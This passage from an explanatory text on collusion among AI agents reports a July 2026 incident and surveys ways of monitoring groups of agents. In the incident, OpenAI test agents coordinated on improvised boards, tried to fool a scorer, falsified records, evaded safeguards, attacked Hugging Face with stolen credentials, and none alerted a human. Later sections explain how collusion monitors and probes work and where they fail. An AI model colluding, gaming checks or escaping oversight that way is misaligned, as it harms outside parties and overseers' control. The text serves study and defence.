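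Advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, which is close to what chance would produce. If the channel had no effect, advantage would still rise in about half the models, and a fair coin lands heads at least 11 times in 19 tosses about 32% of the time. In the paper's own significance tests, the average rise of 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19, p = 0.25) was also consistent with no effect. The abstract's statement that most models show "a propensity to collude" is therefore too strong as a description of what the agents did.

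The rise in suspicious talk is much better established. The average rating went up by 0.51, with a confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.71. But it isn't clear that this talk was collusion. On one of the three rating scales, a score of 2 means "mild coordination that could be normal cooperation". In an example message from the paper, an agent tells its partner which task it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicates, which looks a lot like sharing useful notes. Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having another place to talk.

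The measure seems to respond when agents try to collude. When the researchers told the two agents to maximise their joint reward, advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. Some agents plotted without following through, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". In one test, better choices were available, but agents running Kimi K2 gained little from their plans even when they could choose their tasks first.

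A single model might still collude without instructions even if the average model doesn't. The researchers ran GPT-4.1-mini on 50 versions of the task instead of 10 and found an average rise in advantage of 2.18, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 4.30. But they had picked this model from 19 because its result in the first test was large. A result selected this way is probably partly luck, so the finding needs a fresh test.

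The researchers knew which two agents had the private channel, but an auditor outside the laboratory would also have to work out which agents to compare. A team of six has 15 possible pairs, and unless all six agents have equal regret, at least one pair will show a positive coalition advantage even if no agents have colluded.

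## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on August 26. On the same day, two researchers from the AI evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They used the agents' messages and written reasoning to work out how the group had formed and what it was trying to do.

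### How the agents found each other

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task names a program and a flaw in it, and the agent must use that flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks appear to be impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These make up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

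OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in separate environments, but they all fetched software from the same store. In May, an agent in a training run had left a note in the store asking for a missing file, and others had started doing the same. OpenAI replaced the store on July 6 and restarted its tests the next day. On July 8, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible, noticed traces of other agents in the new store, and posted a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

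Most agents never took part. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6% used this message board. Agents were generally more likely to take part when their task was harder or they had more time to work on it.

### Shared aims and roles

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed that the scorer would also read their records and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

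About ten hours after the first message, another agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a larger computing budget. PHASEONE10841 gave it a file of notes, and the new agent then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Some recipients passed on parts of their work. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the new agent.

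The agents also developed rules for working together. They used words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with one another. When one agent fell silent, a teammate announced a countdown, heard no objection and took over its job. The first agent later returned and thanked the teammate. The rules didn't always work. One agent proposed a high-stakes step and allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto. After another agent accidentally posted under someone else's name, 19 agents adopted digital signatures, but at least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

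In the course of all this, the agents got round several safeguards and falsified some of their own records.

### Persuasion and sacrifice

The effort to fool the scorer was a social dilemma, because some experiments could ruin the chances of the agent that ran them, while the results would help the other agents. An agent that cared only about its own score would have left these experiments to others, but Wijk and colleagues didn't notice any free-riding. Agents rarely traded favours explicitly.

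Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to disqualify them. Other agents tried to recruit both poisoned agents and agents that had nearly used up their budgets for risky experiments. One poisoned agent promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off. Another agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that the poisoned agent had no score to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. The poisoned agent wrote that its gut was against the idea but that "continuity and fairness" favoured it. It appears to have agreed, although the investigators couldn't confirm that it ran the experiment.

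Suppose a poisoned agent thinks it has a 5% chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. By volunteering, it would give up 0.05 expected passes of its own and add 3 for the others, so it should volunteer if it values another agent's pass at more than a sixtieth of its own. An agent with a 60% chance of passing would have to value another's pass at more than a fifth of its own. This difference may explain why recruiters approached poisoned agents, and it fits the earlier finding that coding agents do favours when they give up little by helping. Some agents refused. The agent that first proposed a way to gather information about the scorer removed its own version minutes before submitting, because it thought the risk to its task was too high.

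The poisoned agents were mistaken about what they had to lose. Each could have passed by submitting the flag it had already seen.

### The attack and the dissenters

On July 10, an agent found valid Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent gained access to files on a Hugging Face server. The share of the board's active agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90%.

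Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. The model classified 97 agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' records. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. Direct orders therefore don't explain why most of the agents joined. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents' attempts to steal solutions.

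Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. A third avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials.

The group's veto did stop one plan. An agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent vetoed this because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that cast the veto seems to have been the one that found the credentials and first got into the server.

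No agent is known to have alerted a human. A search of about 1,300 agents' records found three to six that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task. Others reasoned that they had no way to report, but didn't look for one. Some instead raised their concerns on the message board, whose readers were the other agents.

Some OpenAI staff had already seen agents using earlier message boards. One team noticed this in late May, and on June 27 security staff traced an alert to a board and decided that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the communication was. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical commentary, points out that staff who saw the boards did not report them to their superiors. A warning from an agent might not have reached those superiors either.

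### How it ended

At around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. By early that day, all eleven agents that the investigators ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped. The investigators don't know why the agents stopped, but they think an outside process probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on July 20, a day after an alert about activity in its own systems. Some of the agents behind that later activity ran on a different model. They found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain access.

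### Collusion, cascade, collective agent or copies?

The incident was collusion as defined in the previous section: cooperation against the system's purpose or the outsiders its rules protect. OpenAI had the authority to set the purpose, and it wanted the agents to work separately and use only the flaw named in each task. The agents cooperated to avoid these restrictions, and harmed another company. The collusion has three possible explanations, and more than one may be true.

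The first is a *cascade*, in which agents copied one another's beliefs and actions. Agents rushed to join the attack after news of a success appeared on the board. The mistaken belief about the scorer also lasted for days, although the agents corrected other errors, such as a false prediction of when their environments would restart. An agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it couldn't report that a plain flag would pass. However, agents that had read the ExploitGym paper may have formed the mistaken belief independently.

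The group may also have become a *collective agent*. It could use the results of experiments that ended the run of the agent performing them, which that agent couldn't do alone. Its projects also outlasted individual members, as when PHASEONE10841 handed over its notes. The evidence for a separate group goal is much weaker, since the agents already wanted to pass the test before they met. The attack faded after its coordinators stopped, but so many other agents stopped at the same time that this doesn't show whether the group depended on its leaders.

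Finally, the agents may have *shared one disposition*. About 95% of them ran on a single research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. OpenAI found that training had occasionally rewarded agents for using improvised channels to work together. The agents often understood very terse messages at once, and two of them seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. A shared disposition could explain why so many agents were willing to take part, but not why hundreds changed course within a few hours.

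Experiments could help to separate these explanations:

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | Correct the false belief about the scorer early on | Most of the work on fooling the scorer stops |
| Collective agent | Remove only the coordinators | Other agents take over the same projects |
| Copies of one disposition | Run the agents with no way to communicate | Many attempt similar attacks separately |

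The investigators couldn't run any of these because they had no access to the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. OpenAI did create a new test of how readily models break into infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from its products could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. So even if the agents shared a disposition, it probably depended heavily on their circumstances. The most plausible account for now is that shared training made the agents willing to cooperate, and the message board turned this willingness into a large attack.

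### How independent was the investigation?

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited them to seven questions about events between June 26 and July 13, and nearly all their data came from July 7 onwards. The questions didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether the safeguards were adequate or how well OpenAI had responded. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report and let them quote only thirty passages of the agents' original reasoning.

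They also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. The investigators warn that it may also have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated, which matters for the claim that the group was a collective agent. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". Cotra told Axios that the researchers didn't believe the model had deceived them, but could not confirm this.

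Critics objected that an investigation isn't independent if the company under investigation chooses the questions, edits the report and decides whether to invite the investigators back. METR itself had recently called for broader investigations that would ask what motives lay behind such misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

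The investigators reply that they took no payment, apart from free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000, and that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so. They also persuaded OpenAI to give them more data. The first 285 or so records covered about 30% of the relevant activity, while the final set covered just over 90%. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgments in drafting the report, but they stand by its substantive claims.

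This admission is a good reason to be cautious about the report's tone and emphasis, but a weaker reason to doubt the basic facts, many of which embarrass OpenAI. The researchers also checked some of the AI model's work. It had helped them estimate when each action took place, and its estimates for 20 actions were within a few minutes of the times in OpenAI's own records. The narrow scope is a more serious problem because it leaves OpenAI as the only source on how its training contributed to the incident. The two reports agree on the main events, but they aren't fully independent evidence, since both rely on OpenAI's data and OpenAI drew on the outside investigation when writing its own report.

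### When cooperation is the problem

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible tasks and very persistent models. Cotra told Axios that relying on more secure test environments is a "losing battle" if more capable agents have the same motives. Agents had been using the improvised message boards since May, but the attack on Hugging Face was much more unusual, and neither report is enough to show how likely another one is.

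The agents showed all four of the capabilities that Dafoe and colleagues thought cooperation requires: they understood one another's needs, communicated, kept promises and created rules. If they had been better at these things, they would probably have done more damage. OpenAI was the only principal, and its agents weren't doing what it wanted, so the incident was a failure of control. It is also an example of the danger Dafoe and colleagues raised, that a group may cooperate well at the expense of outsiders.

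OpenAI believes the agents' habit of using improvised channels grew out of training with an official collaboration tool. If so, the agents had learned that cooperating is useful, but not when to refuse. Developers who train agents to cooperate should therefore also test whether the agents refuse to join groups they shouldn't, and whether they tell someone.

We can learn much less from the incident about agents with different owners. These agents had the same developer, nearly all ran on the same model, and one agent's success didn't make another worse off. The bakery's and the hotel's agents might be slower to trust each other and would have more reason to keep a useful discovery to themselves.

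## Monitors that watch the whole group

In the July incident, someone reading one agent's records might have seen only an agent that was stuck on its task and asking for help. Only the message board showed how many other agents were working with it. A *group monitor* is a system that observes many agents together and raises an alarm about their joint behaviour.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, describe a monitor in terms that fit almost any design:

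- **Input:** what the monitor observes about each agent, such as its bids or messages.
- **Score:** a number that the monitor calculates for the group after each round. Higher means more suspicious.
- **Threshold:** the score above which the monitor raises an alarm.
- **Alarm time:** the first round in which the score passes the threshold. An alarm that comes after the mill has sold its flour is too late to protect the price.

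### Recall, false alarms and AUROC

Suppose a monitor scores seven groups of purchasing agents. Three are colluding and score 9, 8 and 3. Four are honest and score 7, 5, 2 and 1. With a threshold of 6, the monitor flags the groups that scored 9, 8 and 7. Its *recall* is 2/3, because it catches two of the three colluding groups, and its *false-alarm rate* is 1/4, because it flags one of the four honest ones.

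*AUROC* measures how well the scores separate the two kinds of group without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen colluding group scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Here the colluding group scores higher in 10 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5, and scores that separated the groups perfectly would give 1.

A monitor with a high AUROC can still be useless in practice. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 honest groups score higher than every colluding group, and the other 980 score lower than every colluding group. The AUROC is 0.98. But if the owners will accept a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, they have to set the threshold above every colluding group, so recall is zero. Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate is therefore a better guide to how a monitor will perform.

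False alarms also build up over time. If each check of an honest group has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 100 checks have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Rose and colleagues describe a statistical remedy, which they have yet to test at scale. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1. After each round, the monitor multiplies the score by how many times more likely that round's events are under collusion than under honest behaviour.

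For example, suppose two buyers both bid low in 40% of rounds if they collude and in 20% if they don't. Each round in which both bid low doubles the score, and any other round multiplies it by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. For an honest pair, the expected score stays at 1, and the probability that it reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. The disadvantage is that a colluding pair would take about 45 rounds on average to reach 100.

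### Actions, messages and contacts

Bids, prices and votes are the most direct evidence of harm, and a monitor can use them without reading the agents' messages. *COLOSSEUM*'s regret measure needs only the agents' choices and payoffs. When pricing programs never communicate, there may be no other evidence. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* makes this point about the German petrol stations, whose margins rose although their algorithms had no explicit way to communicate.

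Sometimes the best sign of collusion is something that agents do less often. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents that could adopt secret tools for cooperating. In a bluffing game, colluders challenged other players less often once the tools were active, but bluffed about as often as before. In a second game, the clearest change was that players outside the alliance participated less. A mill that suspects some of its buyers of colluding could therefore count how often they outbid each other and check whether other buyers are dropping out.

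However, a monitor can rarely identify the cause of an outcome from the outcome alone. Two buyers may both bid low because they are colluding or because the harvest was good. Outcomes also tend to be visible only after some of the harm has happened.

Messages can reveal a plan before anyone carries it out, and a person can check what they mean. But the monitor may not have access to the messages that reveal the plan. Mohsin and Rahman simulated committees in which some members secretly colluded to pass the worse of two options. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for that option in public before the vote. A program that used the position each member took in each public message caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

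Mohsin and Rahman treat this as roughly the best that any reader of the public discussion could do. It can't be a strict limit, because a language model reading the same discussions caught 25% of the attempts, presumably by noticing other cues.

A monitor can also look at who contacts whom without reading what they say. *SAIGuard* (2026) describes one such system, G-Safeguard, which represents the agents' exchanges as a graph and uses a neural network to identify harmful agents. Contact patterns would have been enough to raise an alarm in the July incident, because OpenAI had meant to keep those agents apart. These patterns are less informative when agents are supposed to talk, since two agents that talk often may just be sharing useful notes. Normal contact also depends on how the team is organised. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) found that the pattern of connections between agents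 was associated with the kinds of failure they had.

### Looking inside the models

As a language model processes text, its layers produce long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate something about what the model is doing. It typically calculates a weighted sum of them, with the weights trained so that, for example, colluding agents get higher totals than honest ones.

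Rose and colleagues created NARCBench to test probes on groups of agents. In its main part, four agents form a committee and vote between two options. In half of the runs, two of them also receive a private channel for planning and secret instructions to steer the vote. The benchmark has 50 scenarios from 17 fields, including medicine, finance and law. The researchers trained each probe on 16 fields and tested it on the remaining one.

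The monitor must then combine the four agents' scores into one. Suppose the scores are 2.1, 1.9, 0.2 and 0. The monitor could use the highest score, 2.1, or the gap between the average of the top two and the average of the bottom two, which is 2.0 − 0.1 = 1.9. If an unusual topic raised all four scores to 2, the highest score would still look suspicious, but the gap would be zero. The gap would also be zero if all four agents were colluding. Rose and colleagues found that no single method was best for every model and task.

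All four models reached an AUROC of 1.00 on the committees. The probes' training data contained no card games, but the best method for each model still reached 0.99 to 1.00 on a blackjack game in which one player hid information about the cards in ordinary table talk. Claude Sonnet, reading the players' conversation, caught only 11 of the 20 colluding games, even after seeing examples from the probes' training data.

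The probes did less well on six other kinds of task, such as sabotaged code reviews and slanted news reports. The best method there caught 38% of colluding groups at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Probes of this kind need examples of collusion to learn from, and a new kind of collusion may not resemble them. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing agents with one another. The method translates each agent's activations into words that the model is disposed to produce, and looks for words that two agents share more strongly with each other than with the rest. If "mislead" comes up for only two of the four committee members, those two become suspects. The method ignores words that come up equally for all four, such as "audit", because they probably come from the task.

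On NARCBench's committees, this method reached an average AUROC of 0.78 after one round of discussion and 0.92 after three. When it detected collusion, it correctly split the four agents into a colluding pair and an honest pair 99% of the time, but it couldn't identify which pair was colluding. It works only if all the agents run on the same model and have similar roles. On the six other kinds of task, where roles differed, it did no better than chance.

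### Told to collude, or decided to?

In NARCBench, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore get a perfect score by detecting the instruction, whatever the agent decided to do. Mohsin and Rahman tested this with 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 simulated code reviews. They gave some agents the same secret instruction as the colluders, plus a sentence stating that they had decided not to go along, and these agents refused to take part.

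A probe trained by NARCBench's method did not distinguish the colluders from the refusers. Its AUROC was 0.46, about what random scores would give. Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS, a published detector that flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. Their version flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

Another flaw they found is that NARCBench scored its committees after the vote, when successful colluders have by definition already voted for their target. A rule that flagged any committee in which somebody voted for the target had an AUROC of 0.990 without using activations. The rule detected nothing before the vote, when an alarm could still change the result.

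Mohsin and Rahman then trained a new probe that treated refusers as honest. Before the vote, it caught 86% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, but it too depended mainly on the instruction. When the researchers deleted the instruction and the private messages from the text and ran the same replies through the model again, the probe's AUROC for telling colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. The probe flagged 59% of the groups that had received the instruction but never acted on it. Part of the fall in AUROC may have come from the unfamiliar kind of text, but that doesn't explain those false alarms.

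To isolate the decision to collude, researchers gave agents identical instructions and let each one choose whether to take part. A probe trained to separate colluders from refusers can't rely on the instruction, because every agent received it. With the instruction deleted, the probe still distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.73, so the activations seem to carry some trace of the decision. The probe was a weak monitor, catching 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate and 24% at 0.1%. Honest agents that coordinated in private caused its worst false alarms, and training it on more examples didn't help.

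The same doubt applies to Molinari and Bettineschi's method, since they also used NARCBench. Two agents may share the word "mislead" because they are planning to mislead someone, or because they have both just read an instruction to do so.

A probe that detects instructions can still be useful, because if an attacker slips a secret instruction into the text that the bakery's agent reads, the baker will want to know even if the agent ignores it. Mohsin and Rahman also trained the goal of colluding into some agents' weights, so that no prompt mentioned it. The probe that had relied on instructions separated these agents from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995, but at its old threshold it also flagged 21 to 28% of the honest groups.

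Thresholds often fail to carry over from one setting to another. A threshold that gave 1% false alarms on committees gave 2.5% on code reviews, and one set on code reviews gave 4.0% on committees. Owners can correct this by resetting the threshold on records of honest work, which requires no examples of collusion.

The experiments mostly used a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, and one person wrote all the scenarios. They still show that a near-perfect score on NARCBench doesn't mean a probe can detect a decision to collude, but they leave open whether probes on larger models would do better.

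It is also unclear whether probes can detect collusion that agents begin without any instruction. Rose and colleagues tested this on pairs of agents that reviewed each other's work. A software fault kept the agents from sending enough information for a proper check, but they sometimes approved the work anyway. The AUROC of the five methods ranged from 0.49 to 0.73. Agents wrote something that gave the collusion away in only 2 of the 229 rounds counted as collusive, and the researchers can't rule out that the agents were just judging badly. Where agents do discuss their collusion openly, reading the messages can work much better. On one such set of conversations, Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than chance, while a program based only on which words occurred reached 0.89.

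### When collusion is rare

Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, most alarms will be false if nearly all groups are honest. Suppose one group in 1,000 is colluding, and a firm uses the probe trained on agents' decisions to monitor 100,000 groups. The probe flags 45 of the 100 colluding groups and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only 45 of the 1,044 alarms, or about 4%, are correct.

The table shows the share of alarms that are right at other rates of collusion, and with the stricter threshold.

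| Groups that collude | 45% recall, 1% false alarms | 24% recall, 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 83% | 96% |
| 1 in 100 | 31% | 71% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 19% |

With the stricter threshold, each alarm is more likely to be real, but the monitor misses three quarters of the colluding groups. The threshold is also harder to set accurately. Mohsin and Rahman had 3,894 harmless discussions, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means about four false alarms, and a few more or fewer would change the estimated rate a lot.

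Nobody knows how common collusion is among real agents, so a firm can't tell which row applies to it. It may accept alarms that are right 4% of the time if each one only triggers a quick second check, but not if each one shuts down a group.

### Information that no member carries alone

Some researchers measure whether a group behaves as a unit, without looking for particular words or actions. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of information that agents' behaviour can carry about an outcome. *Unique* information is available from only one agent, *redundant* information from any of several agents, and *synergistic* information only from several agents taken together.

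Suppose the mill stocks enough white flour for one buyer and enough brown for one buyer, and the bakery and the hotel each order white or brown at random. The mill runs short if both order the same kind. Knowing only one order doesn't help you predict a shortage, because the chance is 50% either way, but knowing both lets you predict it with certainty. Together, the two orders carry one bit of information about the shortage, all of it synergistic.

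The two buyers in this example aren't coordinating, so synergy alone doesn't prove coordination. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) therefore measured how a group's behaviour develops over time and compared it with shuffled records in which any real coordination would be lost. Each agent in a group of ten chose a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate or see each other's choices. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react in the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they need to behave differently.

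One of Riedl's measures is

*S* = *I*(group's error now; group's next error) − Σ *I*(one agent's number now; group's next error),

where *I* is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, and the sum runs over all ten agents. If the group's current error reveals 0.6 bits about the next error and each agent's number reveals 0.02, then *S* = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. A positive value means that the group's behaviour is more predictable than its members' separate contributions can explain.

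Across 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, the typical value was above zero after a correction for bias. But only about 3.5% of the groups were individually significant at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce. The evidence comes from pooling hundreds of groups, so this test wouldn't work for monitoring a single group.

The measure can also miss simple kinds of collusion. If the ten agents are near-copies and each reveals 0.1 bits, *S* = 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4, because the formula subtracts the same information ten times. If two mills always charge the same price, their prices carry mostly redundant information, so they might not stand out either. Riedl and Rosas say that fully separating the three kinds of information becomes impractical with six or more agents. Riedl therefore also examined pairs and trios, but this approach can miss patterns that involve more agents.

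Even a reliable measure of synergy wouldn't separate good groups from bad ones. In Riedl's experiment, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better. An overseer could at most use the measures to detect that some agents have started to act together, and someone would then have to find out what they are doing.

### Stalls, spreading errors and escalation

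Simpler monitors can catch some other failures. When agents try to agree on a number, software can track the gap between the highest and lowest proposals and raise an alarm if it hasn't narrowed for five rounds. The owners would then know that the group had stalled, though not whether the cause was a traitor, a crash or a hard question.

Escalation is also easy to track when it has a natural scale. In the textbook example, where the price rose by about 26% a round, an alarm set at three times the usual price would go off after five rounds. Conflicts like the one between the groups of Claude agents are harder to track, because somebody has to decide in advance whether deleting a rival's file is worse than blocking the rival's access.

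To detect a spreading error, a monitor could estimate how many other agents each affected agent passes it to. True and useful news spreads the same way, so the monitor also has to recognise that the claim is wrong.

*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested how well existing methods recognise errors. Teams of agents worked through a kind of escape room, where they had to choose the order of the puzzles, read the clues, solve the puzzles and use the results. Software labelled every error automatically by checking each step against the right answer. The paper compared 25 detectors on 17,180 actions, about a fifth of which were wrong.

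The best detector reached an AUROC of 0.88, but it was trained on thousands of labelled actions, which most companies won't have. The best detector trained without labelled errors reached 0.70, and several were close to chance. Depending on the model, between 8 and 30% of the errors occurred in puzzles that the team solved anyway, so a monitor that checked only results would have missed them.

When one error led to others, most detectors caught the errors in the middle of the chain more often than isolated errors of the same kind, but tended to catch the original error less often. The original error matters most for stopping a cascade. Detectors were close to chance, at 0.51 on average, on mistakes in choosing the order of the puzzles, possibly because an agent that picks the wrong puzzle may do nothing else that looks unusual at the time.

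### Partial views and private data

Most of these tests assume that one monitor can observe every agent. When agents have different owners, each owner may see only its own agent. The bakery and the hotel can each read their own agent's messages, and the mill sees both bids but not the reasoning behind them.

Missing a few agents can greatly reduce what a monitor finds. A monitor that covers a random half of the agents in a market will observe both members of a colluding pair only about a quarter of the time. With 80% coverage, this rises to 64%.

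Schmidt Sciences asks for methods that can detect collusion from such partial observations, ideally while preserving privacy. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) proposes a monitor for this situation. It would combine statistical links between agents' behaviour with the timing of their actions and their use of tools, and wouldn't need access to their models. The paper's results are placeholders, so the monitor is only a design so far.

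Some kinds of evidence require owners to disclose more than others. A marketplace already has the bids. Contact records reveal who trades with whom, which may be a commercial secret even if nobody reads the messages. Messages can reveal the highest price a buyer would pay. Probes require each model's activations, which companies that sell access to closed models usually don't provide.

Pooling this data is also risky, because a monitor that showed the bakery and the hotel each other's bids would give them the information they need to collude against the mill. An outside party could instead collect the bids and release only an alarm, or the firms could use cryptography to calculate a joint score without revealing the data behind it. Either way, somebody has to decide who receives the alarm, since the two buyers have little reason to act on a warning that they are paying too little.

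### Monitors that share a blind spot

Companies often use language models to monitor other language models, and models tend to make similar mistakes. The July investigation had this weakness, because it relied on a model that had taken part in the attack. If the bakery's agent doesn't recognise that a message is suspicious, a monitor running on the same model may not either.

A monitor's performance can also depend on which model it is watching. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, one language-model detector's AUROC varied by nearly 0.38 depending on the agents' model. Detectors trained on many labelled errors were much more stable. A company that switches its agents to a new model should therefore test its monitor again, even if the task hasn't changed.

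Using two monitors helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose two monitors each have 45% recall and a 1% false alarm rate, and a firm acts only when both raise an alarm. If their results are independent, both will flag about 20 of the 100 colluding groups in the earlier example and about 10 of the 99,900 honest ones, so two thirds of the joint alarms will be correct. But if the second monitor flags a fifth of the honest groups that the first one flagged, there will be about 200 false joint alarms, and only 9% of all joint alarms will be correct. A probe combined with a check on bids is likely to do better than two probes on the same model, because a private conversation between honest agents could trigger both probes without affecting the bids.

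## Tracing and stopping a collective failure

Suppose a group monitor raises an alarm about the agents that sell, carry and buy flour. Somebody has to find out which agents or interactions caused the trouble, decide what immediate action to take, and have the authority to take it. They often have to stop the damage before they know the cause. But if firms restart their agents without finding the cause, the same failure will probably happen again.

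### Finding the cause

Cemri and colleagues (2025) published a taxonomy of 14 ways teams of agents fail, along with more than 1,600 annotated records of such teams at work. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) summarises the taxonomy's three groups. The first covers faults in the system's design or instructions, such as when nobody tells an agent which day to order for. The second covers misalignment between agents, such as when one ignores another's message. The third covers problems with checking and stopping, such as when a team declares a job finished without testing the result.

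*Failure attribution* means using the record of a failed job to identify which agent was responsible and at which step it went wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call a mistake *decisive* if correcting it would have made the job succeed, assuming that earlier steps stayed the same and later ones went right. If several mistakes qualify, they blame the earliest.

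The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failures. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling them, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels. The best automatic methods at the time correctly identified the agent responsible for 53.5% of the failures and the step responsible for 14.2%.

Accuracy has improved since then. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and works backwards, following handoffs between agents and distinctive numbers or phrases that recur. A language model then reads the related steps together. With this method, Claude Sonnet 5.5 named the right agent in 70% of the Who&When failures and the right step in 46%, compared with 28% for the right step when it read the whole record. Part of the improvement since 2025 comes from an easier test, because the model was always given the correct answer to the team's task.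 On records that averaged 156 steps, and without the correct answers, the best method found the right step 24% of the time.

Scores also depend heavily on the benchmark. The method in *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the right step in 91% of failures on one benchmark, but in 45% and 33% on the two parts of Who&When. For the first benchmark, the researchers trained it on other failures from the same collection, whose records average only 7.5 steps.

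When records are very long, models tend to settle on the first plausible cause. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, repeatedly told Claude Opus 4.8 to challenge its answer and look for evidence it hadn't read. Its score for naming the causes of 50 failures rose from 0.47 to 0.61, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.48 when only asked to reconsider. GPT-5.5, however, gained equally from either prompt. On short records, the extra prompting often made models abandon a correct answer.

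A firm therefore shouldn't punish or redesign an agent because of one automatic verdict. Verdicts on many failures are more useful. On one team in Who&When, all three methods that Zhang and colleagues tested identified the agent that caused the most failures, even though they usually got the step wrong.

### When blame has no single answer

Suppose the mill's agent labels a damp batch "dry". The haulier's agent should test the batch but skips the test, and the bakery's agent trusts the paperwork and accepts the flour. Either a correct label or a proper test would have prevented the loss, so both errors are decisive. The earliest-error rule blames the mill's agent because it acted first, even if the haulier's agent was more careless.

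The firms can prevent further losses without apportioning blame. If the mill mislabels 2% of batches and the haulier independently skips 5% of tests, 0.1% of batches cause a loss. Halving either error rate halves the losses, so the firms should start with whichever is cheaper to fix. They need to apportion blame only to decide who pays, and their contract can settle that in advance.

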